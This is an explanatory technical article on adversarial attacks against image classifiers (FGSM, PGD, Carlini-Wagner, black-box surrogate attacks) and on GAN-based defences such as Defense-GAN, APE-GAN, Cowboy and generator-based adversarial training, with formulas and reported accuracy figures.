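# Adversarial defences trained with a generator and a discriminator: training instability and robustness across attacks

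## What adversarial attacks and generative adversarial networks are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The classifier is typically a neural network that sorts images into categories, and the change can be too small for a person to see. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Some defences against adversarial examples train two networks in this way, then use one of them to clean incoming images, flag suspicious ones, or act as the classifier.

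Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes demonstrations of attacks on spam filters in 2004 and dates the first effective gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) first appeared in 2014.

### How large a change counts as small

To a classifier, a grey image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attack adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and it means something only together with a norm, which is a rule for turning the whole list δ into one size. Three norms matter here:

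$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to the full budget.

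The norm used to measure a perturbation affects which attacks are allowed. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels (28 by 28), with values usually scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of size 0.3 in ℓ∞, 8.4 in ℓ2 and 235.2 in ℓ1. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the second. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such measure perfectly matches human perception. Researchers use norms because they are precise and easy to compute.

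Papers also use different pixel scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The 8 is on a scale of 0 to 255, which is about 0.03 on the scale above, or about a tenth of the MNIST budget.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and labels the image "three" if the score is positive and "seven" if it is negative. A perturbation shifts the score by the sum of each weight times the change to its pixel. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and gets the largest shift by changing every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens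 and Szegedy, 2014) gives this shift as ε·m·n for n pixels and weights of average size m.

With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3, the attack shifts the score by 0.3 × 784 × 0.01 = 2.35. If the score starts at 1.2, which the logistic function converts to a 77% probability of "three", the attack lowers it to −1.15 and the probability to 24%. No pixel contributes more than 0.003 to the shift. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. It typically shifts the score by 0.3 × 0.01 × √784, or 0.084. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real linear model that told threes from sevens, with ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

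They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since common designs are made almost linear so that they are easy to train. The later evidence is mixed. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at their edges, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one, which contradicts the strict form of the argument. But Carlini and Wagner found that the score of the attacker's chosen class rose almost linearly along the straight path from clean image to adversarial example (correlation above 0.9). Both results can hold, because a curve made of many short segments can still be nearly straight. The linear case shows how tiny changes accumulate, but it does not fully explain why deep networks have adversarial examples.

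### Three standard attacks

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the classifier does on image x with correct label y. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the linear recipe to any network:

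$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

FGSM takes one step using one gradient, so it needs very little compute. It is exact for the linear classifier above and an approximation for deeper models, but it can still greatly reduce an undefended network's accuracy. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean digits to 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

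Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of perturbations the budget allows, and Π is a projection that moves the image back inside the budget if a step leaves it. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, starting each run at a random point inside the budget. For a handful of images, they restarted the attack 100,000 times, and the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The experiments make that plausible for the networks tested, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that rare points with much higher loss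 could exist undiscovered.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner fix the damage, a switch to some chosen class t, and look for the smallest change that achieves it:

$$\text{minimise}\;\; \|\delta\|_p+c\cdot f(x+\delta)\quad\text{with } x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The function f is zero or less exactly when the classifier assigns the image to class t. Carlini and Wagner's preferred version takes the highest score among the other classes and subtracts the score of t. It uses the raw scores, called logits, instead of the probabilities computed from them. Those probabilities barely change near a confidently classified image, so they give the search almost no gradient to follow. The constant c balances the size of the change against the success of the attack, and a binary search finds a good value.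 Writing each pixel of the attacked image as ½(tanh w + 1) keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping. In their comparison of methods, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. The attack is slow, but it finds very small perturbations.

An attack of this kind, with a class chosen in advance, is *targeted*. An *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong answer.

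### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need gradients, and computing gradients needs the weights. Researchers therefore sort attackers by what they know.

A **white-box** attacker knows the design and weights of the classifier and of any defence around it. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) explicitly includes knowledge of the defence in its definition, and in one of its test settings the attacker also knows the defence's random seed. NIST likewise classes adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence using knowledge of its details, as white-box.

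A **black-box** attacker has no access to the network's weights or other internals. A **grey-box** attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. These terms are used loosely. Mądry and colleagues call attacks crafted on a separately trained copy of the same network "black-box", but under NIST's definitions an attacker who knows that much is grey-box. A black-box result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had access to.

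Without the weights, an attacker can train a surrogate model, attack that with white-box methods, and send the resulting images to the real target. This often works because different models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how little it takes:

1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit.
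2. Ask the target to label them, and train a surrogate on the answers.
3. Nudge each image in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, which yields new images that reveal more about the target's boundaries.
4. Label the new images with the target, retrain, and repeat.

The attackers saw only the target's labels, not its probabilities. MetaMind's commercial image classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made this way. An attacker who cannot query the target has to train a surrogate model on similar data instead, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) recommends attacking several surrogates at once to make the examples more likely to transfer.

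Queries can also replace the surrogate altogether. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient by adding random noise u to the image, then subtracting the same noise, and comparing the target's probabilities P for the class they wanted:

$$g\approx\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

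Noise patterns that raise the probability get a large weight in the sum, so the sum points roughly along the true gradient, and PGD can use it instead. Against a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack produced the attacker's chosen class 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label, Ilyas and colleagues' attack succeeded 90% of the time, with a median of 2.7 million queries. More recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

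*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) uses "adaptive black-box" for an attacker who can choose which queries to send, whether or not the attack is adapted to a defence. Below, "adaptive attack" always means an attack designed for a particular defence.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples made against it. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

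$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is an attack that finds, for each image, the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images in 2014, and described the procedure as learning to play an adversarial game.

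If the outer problem reaches a low value, no perturbation in S does much harm to the images it covers. However, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a stronger attack might find a harmful perturbation that PGD missed. The guarantee also doesn't extend to perturbations outside S. For example, training a classifier with an ℓ∞ budget doesn't guarantee robustness to rotating an image or making large changes to a few pixels.

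### The GAN game

A GAN also has a minimum and a maximum, but its purpose is to produce new data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it in 2014. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The two networks share one objective:

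$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated images a probability near 0. Training is a minimax game that adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. G can lower the sum only by producing images that D scores as real. Each round of training updates D one or more times and then G once.

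For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the distributions of real and generated images. An image three times as likely under the real data as under the generator should therefore score 0.75. At the game's solution, the two distributions match, D outputs ½ everywhere, and the objective equals −log 4. The proof that training reaches this solution assumes that each update changes the generator's distribution directly. Real training changes network weights instead, so the proof no longer applies, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes. This is one reason GANs are hard to train.

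### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" describes an attacked input in "adversarial example" and a training opponent in "generative adversarial network" (GAN). Goodfellow and colleagues warned readers about this confusion in the first GAN paper. An adversarial example is made by optimising the input to a classifier, which does not by itself train a model, whereas a GAN is a method for training a generator.

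Adversarial training is closely related to both adversarial attacks and GANs. It is a minimax game like a GAN, but the classifier's opponent is a search procedure that starts over on every image and has no weights of its own. If a generator that outputs perturbations replaces that search, the opponent becomes an attacker network that improves alongside the classifier, as a GAN's generator and discriminator improve together. Other defences use the game for different purposes. Samangouei and colleagues train a GAN on clean images and then use its generator as a purifier, a model that removes perturbations from inputs before they reach the classifier. A discriminator can also learn to distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones and flag the attacked ones.

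Anyone who wants to rely on such a defence needs to know why a pair of networks trained this way is so hard to optimise, and whether a defence trained once can protect any classifier behind it. They also need to know whether robustness against one attack carries over to others, both from black-box attackers and from white-box attackers who know the defence.

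## Building a defence that cleans the input with a generator

Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a purifier in front of it. For each input image, the purifier searches for the most similar image that a GAN's generator can produce, and the classifier labels that image instead of the original. Newer purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *NADD* (2026) describes these models as the current state of the art for purification.

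### The Defense-GAN algorithm

1. Train a GAN on clean images. Labels are unnecessary.
2. For each incoming image x, search for the list of numbers z whose generated image G(z) is closest to x.
3. Give that generated image, G(z*), to the classifier.
4. Optionally, reject x if G(z*) is too far from it.

For the first step, Samangouei and colleagues chose a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is more stable to train. Its objective has no logarithms:

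$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

The discriminator's output now serves as a plain score. Training adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and the generator to narrow it. Training uses no attacked images, and afterwards the defender keeps only the generator.

The second step solves

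$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

by gradient descent. The search starts at a random z, computes how the error changes with each number in z, and moves z a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It takes L such steps while the generator's weights stay fixed. The error has many local minima, so a single search can get stuck at a poor match. Defense-GAN therefore runs R searches from different random starts and keeps the best result.

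The classifier in the third step can learn from the original training images, their reconstructions G(z*), or both. Samangouei and colleagues argued that the choice should hardly matter if the GAN is good enough, because a clean image and its reconstruction would be nearly identical. Their results support this on MNIST but not on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images of the same size. With L = 200 and R = 10, a classifier trained on reconstructions correctly labelled 98.6% of clean MNIST images, compared with 97.1% for one trained on originals. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 91.5% and 83.7%. A defender who adds Defense-GAN to an existing classifier without retraining it can therefore lose several percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

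### Why the search should remove a perturbation

The range of a generator is the set of all images it can produce. Defense-GAN assumes that clean images lie near this range and attacked images lie further away. Projection, which replaces an image with the nearest point in the range, should then change a clean image very little and remove most of the perturbation from an attacked one.

As a simplified case, suppose the range were a flat plane with k dimensions inside the n-dimensional space of images. Projection would remove the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the plane and keep the part along it. For a perturbation in a random direction, the part along the plane has on average k/n of the squared length. With 20 numbers in z and 784 pixels, that is 2.6%, or about 16% of the length. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 size 8.4, and a random perturbation of that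 size would shrink to about 1.3. Real ranges are curved and attacks are not random, so this is only a rough guide. An attacker who knows the generator can also choose a perturbation along the range, which projection doesn't remove, and attacks of this kind later broke Defense-GAN.

The first half of the assumption depends on the quality of the GAN. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that the average distance from clean images to the generator's range shrinks to zero during training if the networks have enough capacity and the generated distribution converges to the real one. Neither condition is guaranteed in practice. In *Invert and Defend* (2019), Lin, Samangouei and colleagues trained a simple GAN on CIFAR-10 and reconstructed clean test images with a 200-step search. A classifier recognised only 44% of the reconstructions.

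They also trained a second network, an encoder, to guess a good starting point for the search. This raised accuracy on the reconstructions to 59%, even though their average pixel error increased from 0.03 to 0.08. A reconstruction with lower pixel error can therefore preserve the class less well. This is a problem for Defense-GAN because its search minimises only pixel error.

The second half of the assumption, that attacked images lie further from the generator's range, has to be tested by experiment. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites experiments from 2018 in which adversarial examples fell mostly in regions where the training distribution has low probability. They support the assumption for the attacks they covered, but an attacker who designs a perturbation with the generator in mind may be able to violate it.

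### Choosing the number of steps and restarts

Samangouei and colleagues measured the effects of L and R on MNIST against a black-box attacker. The attacker started from 150 images, trained a surrogate with a different architecture from the classifier's, and ran FGSM on it with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. An attack through the same surrogate architecture cut the accuracy of a nearly identical, undefended classifier from 96% to 21%.

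The first table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on reconstructions for different numbers of steps, with ten restarts.

| Steps L (R = 10) | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on clean images keeps rising with a longer search, because the match gets closer. Accuracy on attacked images peaks at around 400 to 800 steps and then falls, because the search is matching an image that includes the perturbation. Early steps find the overall shape of the digit, and later ones start to reproduce the perturbation as well, so stopping early is part of the defence.

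The number of restarts has a larger effect:

| Restarts R (L = 100) | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

With a single start, the classifier gets almost a third of clean digits wrong, probably because many searches get stuck at an image of a different digit. More restarts make a good match more likely, but they also lower the final pixel error, so in principle they could reproduce the perturbation too. However, accuracy was still rising at 20 restarts, the most Samangouei and colleagues tried.

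Restarts also add less running time than steps. In the appendix by Samangouei and colleagues, a 50-step search on one NVIDIA Titan X graphics processor took an average of 0.137 seconds with one start, 0.170 with ten and 0.209 with twenty. Searches from different starts can run in parallel, but the steps of each search have to run one after another, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, L. At these rates, 400 steps with ten restarts would take about 1.4 seconds, and 100 steps with twenty restarts about 0.4 seconds. The faster setting was also slightly more accurate on attacked images (94.6% against 93.3%).

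The best settings depend on the data. On Fashion-MNIST under the same attack, a classifier trained on reconstructions reached its peak accuracy of only 55.2% at 800 steps. The accuracy of a classifier trained on original images was still rising slowly at 1,600 steps, the longest search tested. The best settings may also depend on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune for a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect.

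### Rejecting inputs that the generator cannot reproduce

If attacked images lie far from the range, the reconstruction error can also reveal them. Defense-GAN flags an image as attacked when

$$\|G(z^*)-x\|_2^2>\theta$$

where θ is a threshold that the defender chooses. A low threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images.

In tests with FGSM, Samangouei and colleagues found that detection worked well when the search used many steps and restarts. The restarts mattered a great deal, probably because an unlucky search leaves a large error even on a clean image. Small perturbations were hard to detect without many false alarms. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a squared distance of about 71, while changing them by 0.1 gives about 8. The error from imperfect reconstruction doesn't shrink with the perturbation, so it can hide the smaller change.

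Pixel error is also a crude signal for detection. Lin and colleagues instead passed both the incoming image and its reconstruction through the classifier, up to its second-to-last layer, and measured the distance between the two outputs. They report that this worked better than comparing pixels. But the score depends on the classifier, so a defender who replaces it would probably have to set a new threshold.

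### Other generators and better starting points

Three other designs from 2017 and 2018 share Defense-GAN's aim but differ in how they train the generator, how they clean an image, or what they do with the discriminator.

| Design | Attacked images in training | Discriminator after training | Cleaning one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | No | Not used | L gradient steps from each of R starts |
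| Invert-and-Classify | No | Not used | Typically over 2,000 gradient steps |
| APE-GAN | Yes, paired with clean originals | Not used | One pass through the generator |
| Cowboy | No, but they set the detection threshold | Guides the search and flags attacks | 5,000 gradient steps in the main tests |

Invert-and-Classify is almost the same algorithm as Defense-GAN. It searches for the generated image closest to the input, rejects the input if the distance is at least a threshold η, and otherwise proceeds to classification. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues developed it independently and proposed it as a defence in an earlier version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, but the 2019 version presents it only as a step towards an attack that defeats it.

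The generator in this design can come from a variational autoencoder instead of a GAN. In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a short code and another rebuilds the image from it. For MNIST, Jalal and colleagues used the rebuilding network as the generator, with a code of 20 numbers, so this version was trained without a discriminator. For CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, they used a GAN with 128 numbers in z.

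The CelebA experiment protected a classifier that labelled faces as male or female. Its accuracy on clean images was 97% without the defence and 84% with it. FGSM with a budget of 0.05 cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 1%, but the protected one still reached 82%. Imperfect reconstruction therefore lowered accuracy by 13 points, and the attack lowered it by only two more. Carlini-Wagner attacks did more damage, leaving the protected classifier with 65% to 77% depending on the norm. Random guessing would score about 50%, so 65% is weak protection. All these attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the search that reconstructs its input.

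For ImageNet, Jalal and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the trained generator with Deep Image Prior, which adjusts the weights of an untrained network until its output resembles the incoming image. Such networks tend to reproduce natural structure before noise, so stopping early can leave out the perturbation. Jalal and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps for the two smaller perturbation budgets they tested but only 100 for the largest, because a longer run brought the perturbation back. The shorter run also lowered accuracy on clean images from 52% to 35%, compared with 71% for the unprotected classifier. A real defender wouldn't know the attacker's budget and so couldn't choose the number of steps this way.

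Lin and colleagues' encoder addresses a different weakness of Defense-GAN, its slow search from random starting points. To train the encoder, they drew a random z, generated the image G(z), and taught the encoder to recover z from the image. This requires the finished generator but none of its training data. They also trained a new discriminator to tell the generator's images from the versions rebuilt through the encoder, which made the rebuilt images sharper. When an image arrives, the encoder supplies one starting point in place of the R random ones. Lin and colleagues say that a search from there needs very few steps, although they ran 1,000 in their defence experiments.

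### Cleaning in a single pass

APE-GAN avoids the search altogether. In the design that Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, proposed, the generator takes an attacked image x′ as its input and outputs a cleaned version. Its training data are pairs, each with a clean image x and an FGSM version of it. The discriminator learns to tell clean originals from cleaned images. For one pair, the generator's loss is

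$$\ell_G=0.7\cdot\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\big(x_{ij}-G(x')_{ij}\big)^2+0.3\cdot\big[1-\log D(G(x'))\big]$$

where W and H are the image's width and height. The first term is the average squared pixel error, which pulls the output towards the particular original. The second falls as the discriminator becomes more confident that the output is a clean image.

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 suggest that the pixel term matters more, but the two terms have different scales. If the generator left a change of 0.3 on every pixel, the first term would be only 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. If the discriminator's score fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the second term would rise by about 0.66. The discriminator can therefore have a large influence on what the generator learns. (The discriminator's own loss, as printed in the paper, contains log D(G(x′)) where a standard GAN has log(1 − D(G(x′))). Taken literally, it would reward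 the discriminator for accepting cleaned images as real, so it is probably a misprint.)

After training, the defender discards the discriminator and passes every incoming image through the generator once. Shen and colleagues tested this on attacks against the classifier alone. Under FGSM at the same budget as in training, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 97.2% on MNIST, from 22.2% to 73.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.1% to 59.9% on ImageNet. On clean images, the generator lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points on ImageNet.

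APE-GAN's architecture helps explain why it does little damage to clean images and why it needs attacked examples for training. In Defense-GAN and Invert-and-Classify, everything about the image has to fit into the short list z, which leaves little room for a perturbation but also loses detail. The middle of APE-GAN's MNIST generator holds 7 × 7 × 128 = 6,272 numbers, eight times as many as the image has pixels, so it can let fine detail through, but nothing in its structure forces the perturbation out. The generator has to learn from examples what to remove, so its protection depends partly on which examples it was trained on. The MNIST version trained on attacks with a budget of 0.3 had an error rate of 2.8% at that budget, but 21% at 0.4.

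Researchers still build cleaners of this type. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) describes a single trained network that converts attacked images into clean ones and restores accuracy from near zero to an average of 72%.

### Using the discriminator's score as well

Cowboy uses both halves of the GAN after training. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, trained an ordinary GAN on clean images and then searched for the z that minimises

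$$\|x-G(z)\|_2^2+2\sigma^2\log\frac{1}{D(G(z))}$$

The first term is Defense-GAN's reconstruction error. The second term penalises generated images that the discriminator scores as unrealistic. The formula comes from treating closeness to x and realism as two independent events and maximising the probability of both. Closeness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and D(G(z)) stands for the probability that the image is realistic.

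The value of σ sets the balance between the two terms. If one candidate has a discriminator score of 0.9 and another has a score of 0.1, the second term differs by 2σ² log 9, or about 4.4σ². With σ = 1, the search selects the more realistic candidate unless its squared error is more than 4.4 higher. With σ = 0.1, that threshold falls to 0.044, and the search behaves almost like Defense-GAN's.

In their comparison, Cowboy beat a cleaner that used only the reconstruction error, as Defense-GAN does, in 18 of 20 combinations of dataset and attack, and tied in the other two. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM, for example, accuracy was 53% with Cowboy and 42% without the discriminator's score. However, both methods ran for 5,000 steps, more than ten times the number that worked best for Defense-GAN in Samangouei and colleagues' MNIST test. A search that long may have reproduced much of the perturbation. The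 results support adding the discriminator's score to a long search, but they don't establish that Cowboy beats a well-tuned Defense-GAN.

On MNIST, Cowboy's accuracy was 81% under PGD but only 15% under the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same attack without the random start. This gap is hard to explain and makes the higher figure less convincing. Cleaning can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 50% to 34% on Fashion-MNIST under one of the weaker attacks.

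Cowboy also uses the discriminator to flag attacks. Santhanam and Grnarova found that it consistently gave attacked images lower scores than clean ones, on four datasets and under five attacks, though it was trained without attacked images. They suggest setting the detection threshold by attacking some images with any convenient method and averaging the discriminator's scores for them. If those scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of the attacked images will score above the threshold and go undetected. A higher threshold would catch more of them but reject more clean images, and on CIFAR-10 some clean images already had low scores.

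In theory, the discriminator outputs ½ for every image at the solution of the GAN game, so its score would carry no information. Cowboy works only because real training stops short of that point. The discriminator also learns only to separate real images from generated ones, so its training doesn't control its scores on other inputs. Santhanam and Grnarova show with a simple two-dimensional example that it can give high scores to regions where it has never seen data. Cowboy therefore relies on attacks not landing in those regions.

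The GAN also needs less training to detect attacks than to clean images. The discriminator separated attacked from clean images even early in training, while cleaning improved unevenly as training went on. Santhanam and Grnarova attribute this unevenness to the instability of GANs.

*AutoGAN* (Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov, 2018) gave the discriminator a still larger role by making it the classifier. The generator rebuilds the input image, as APE-GAN's does, but can be trained with or without attacked examples. The discriminator has two outputs for each class, such as "real three" and "generated three", and adding the pair gives the probability that the digit is a three. With no attacked examples in training, the system correctly classified 89% of FGSM-attacked MNIST digits in one test, compared with 1% for a standard classifier. The paper assumes that an attacker has access only to the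 discriminator, so this result doesn't cover a white-box attacker who also knows the generator.

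## Building a defence that trains the classifier against a second network

Defenders can also change the classifier itself instead of the incoming images. They train it together with an opposing network, which they usually discard afterwards, so classifying an image takes no longer than before. The opposing network can be an attacker, or a discriminator that predicts from the classifier's outputs whether the input was clean or attacked.

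### An attacker network that reads the classifier's gradient

Adversarial training attacks every image in every batch, so the attack has to be fast. FGSM is fast but crude, because it changes every pixel by the same amount. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, trained a generator to make better use of the same information. For an image x with correct label y, the classifier F outputs a probability F(x)_y for that label. The generator receives Δ, the gradient of this probability with respect to the image, and outputs a perturbation G(Δ). Its loss is

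$$L_G=F\big(x+G(\Delta)\big)_y+c_g\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label, and the second keeps the perturbation small. The generator produces huge perturbations if the constant c_g is too low and none if it is too high.

The penalty loosely limits the size of the perturbations, although there is no fixed budget. A generator that always outputs zero has a loss of at most 1, because F(x)_y is a probability. A fully trained generator should do at least as well, so the average squared ℓ2 size of its perturbations should be at most 1/c_g. With c_g = 0.25, for example, this average should be at most 4, which corresponds to an ℓ2 size of 2.

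The classifier's loss mixes clean and attacked images:

$$L_F=\alpha J(x,y)+(1-\alpha)J\big(x+G(\Delta),y\big)$$

Here J is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.5. Training repeats two steps:

1. Take a batch of images, compute Δ for each from the current classifier, and update the generator to lower L_G.
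2. Take another batch, perturb it with the generator, and update the classifier to lower L_F.

Lee and colleagues argued that the generator stays close to its best response if the classifier changes slowly enough. But they gave the classifier a learning rate a thousand times higher than the generator's, which fits this argument poorly.

The clearest benefit was higher accuracy on clean images. Over 50 runs with a deliberately small classifier, average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training on fast gradient attacks raised accuracy by less than 1.5 points on either dataset. Training with the generator was three to four times slower than training on those attacks. The evidence on robustness is limited because the tests used only one-step gradient attacks.

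### An attacker network that reads the image, noise or the label

The gradient Δ depends on the classifier's weights, which complicates the generator's updates. The two networks also lower separate losses, so they aren't playing a single minimax game. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, raised both points and proposed a design with one shared objective:

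$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\sum_i l\big(D_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_i l\big(D_\theta(x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

D is the classifier, with weights θ, and G is the generator, with weights φ. The loss l is again cross-entropy. The coefficient λ controls how much attacked images count relative to clean ones, and Wang and Yu set it to 1. The generator's last layer applies tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, so multiplying by ε keeps the perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget.

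When both networks took one step each, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Wang and Yu therefore ran five generator steps per classifier step on each batch, or 25 on MNIST. They also added a penalty to stabilise training.

The generator doesn't need the image as input. Wang and Yu also tried one that takes only random noise and one that takes only the label. For CIFAR-10, the label version amounts to ten fixed patterns, one per class, but it still cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 91.6% to 11.2%.

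### Why robustness to the generator is a limited guarantee

Wang and Yu distinguish two measures of risk. One allows the worst perturbation within the budget for each image, and the other allows only what a generator can produce:

$$R_{adv}(\theta)=\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}l\big(D_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

$$R_G(\theta)=\max_\phi\sum_i l\big(D_\theta(x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

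Whatever the generator's weights, εG(x_i) is within the budget, so it is one of the perturbations that the first maximum already considers. The loss it causes on each image can't exceed the worst loss for that image. Adding up the images and choosing the best generator gives

$$R_G(\theta)\le R_{adv}(\theta)$$

Training may also miss the best generator, in which case the loss that the defender observes is lower than R_G as well.

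A low R_adv would guarantee that an attacker within the budget could fool only a small share of the images. If a classifier gets an image wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most ½, so the loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. With an average worst-case loss of 0.07, the attacker could therefore fool at most about 10% of the images. A low R_G doesn't guarantee this, because R_adv could be much higher.

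A generator can cause less loss than an attacker who treats each image separately. Suppose the classifier can be fooled on one image of a three only by brightening certain pixels, and on another only by darkening them. Let the loss be 2 on a fooled image and 0.1 otherwise. An attacker who treats each image separately causes a total loss of 4. A generator that reads only the label has to output the same pattern for both images, so it causes a loss of at most 2.1. A generator that reads the image can tell the two apart, but it uses the same limited set of weights for tens of thousands of images, so it may have to make similar compromises.

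Wang and Yu showed the gap on CIFAR-10 by training new generators against three already trained classifiers and comparing them with standard attacks, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/256. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | Undefended classifier | Trained on PGD attacks | Trained against a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 75.3% | 91.1% |
| Generator reading noise | 45.3% | 74.1% | 85.9% |
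| Generator reading the label | 11.2% | 70.2% | 81.5% |
| Small generator reading the image | 31.1% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
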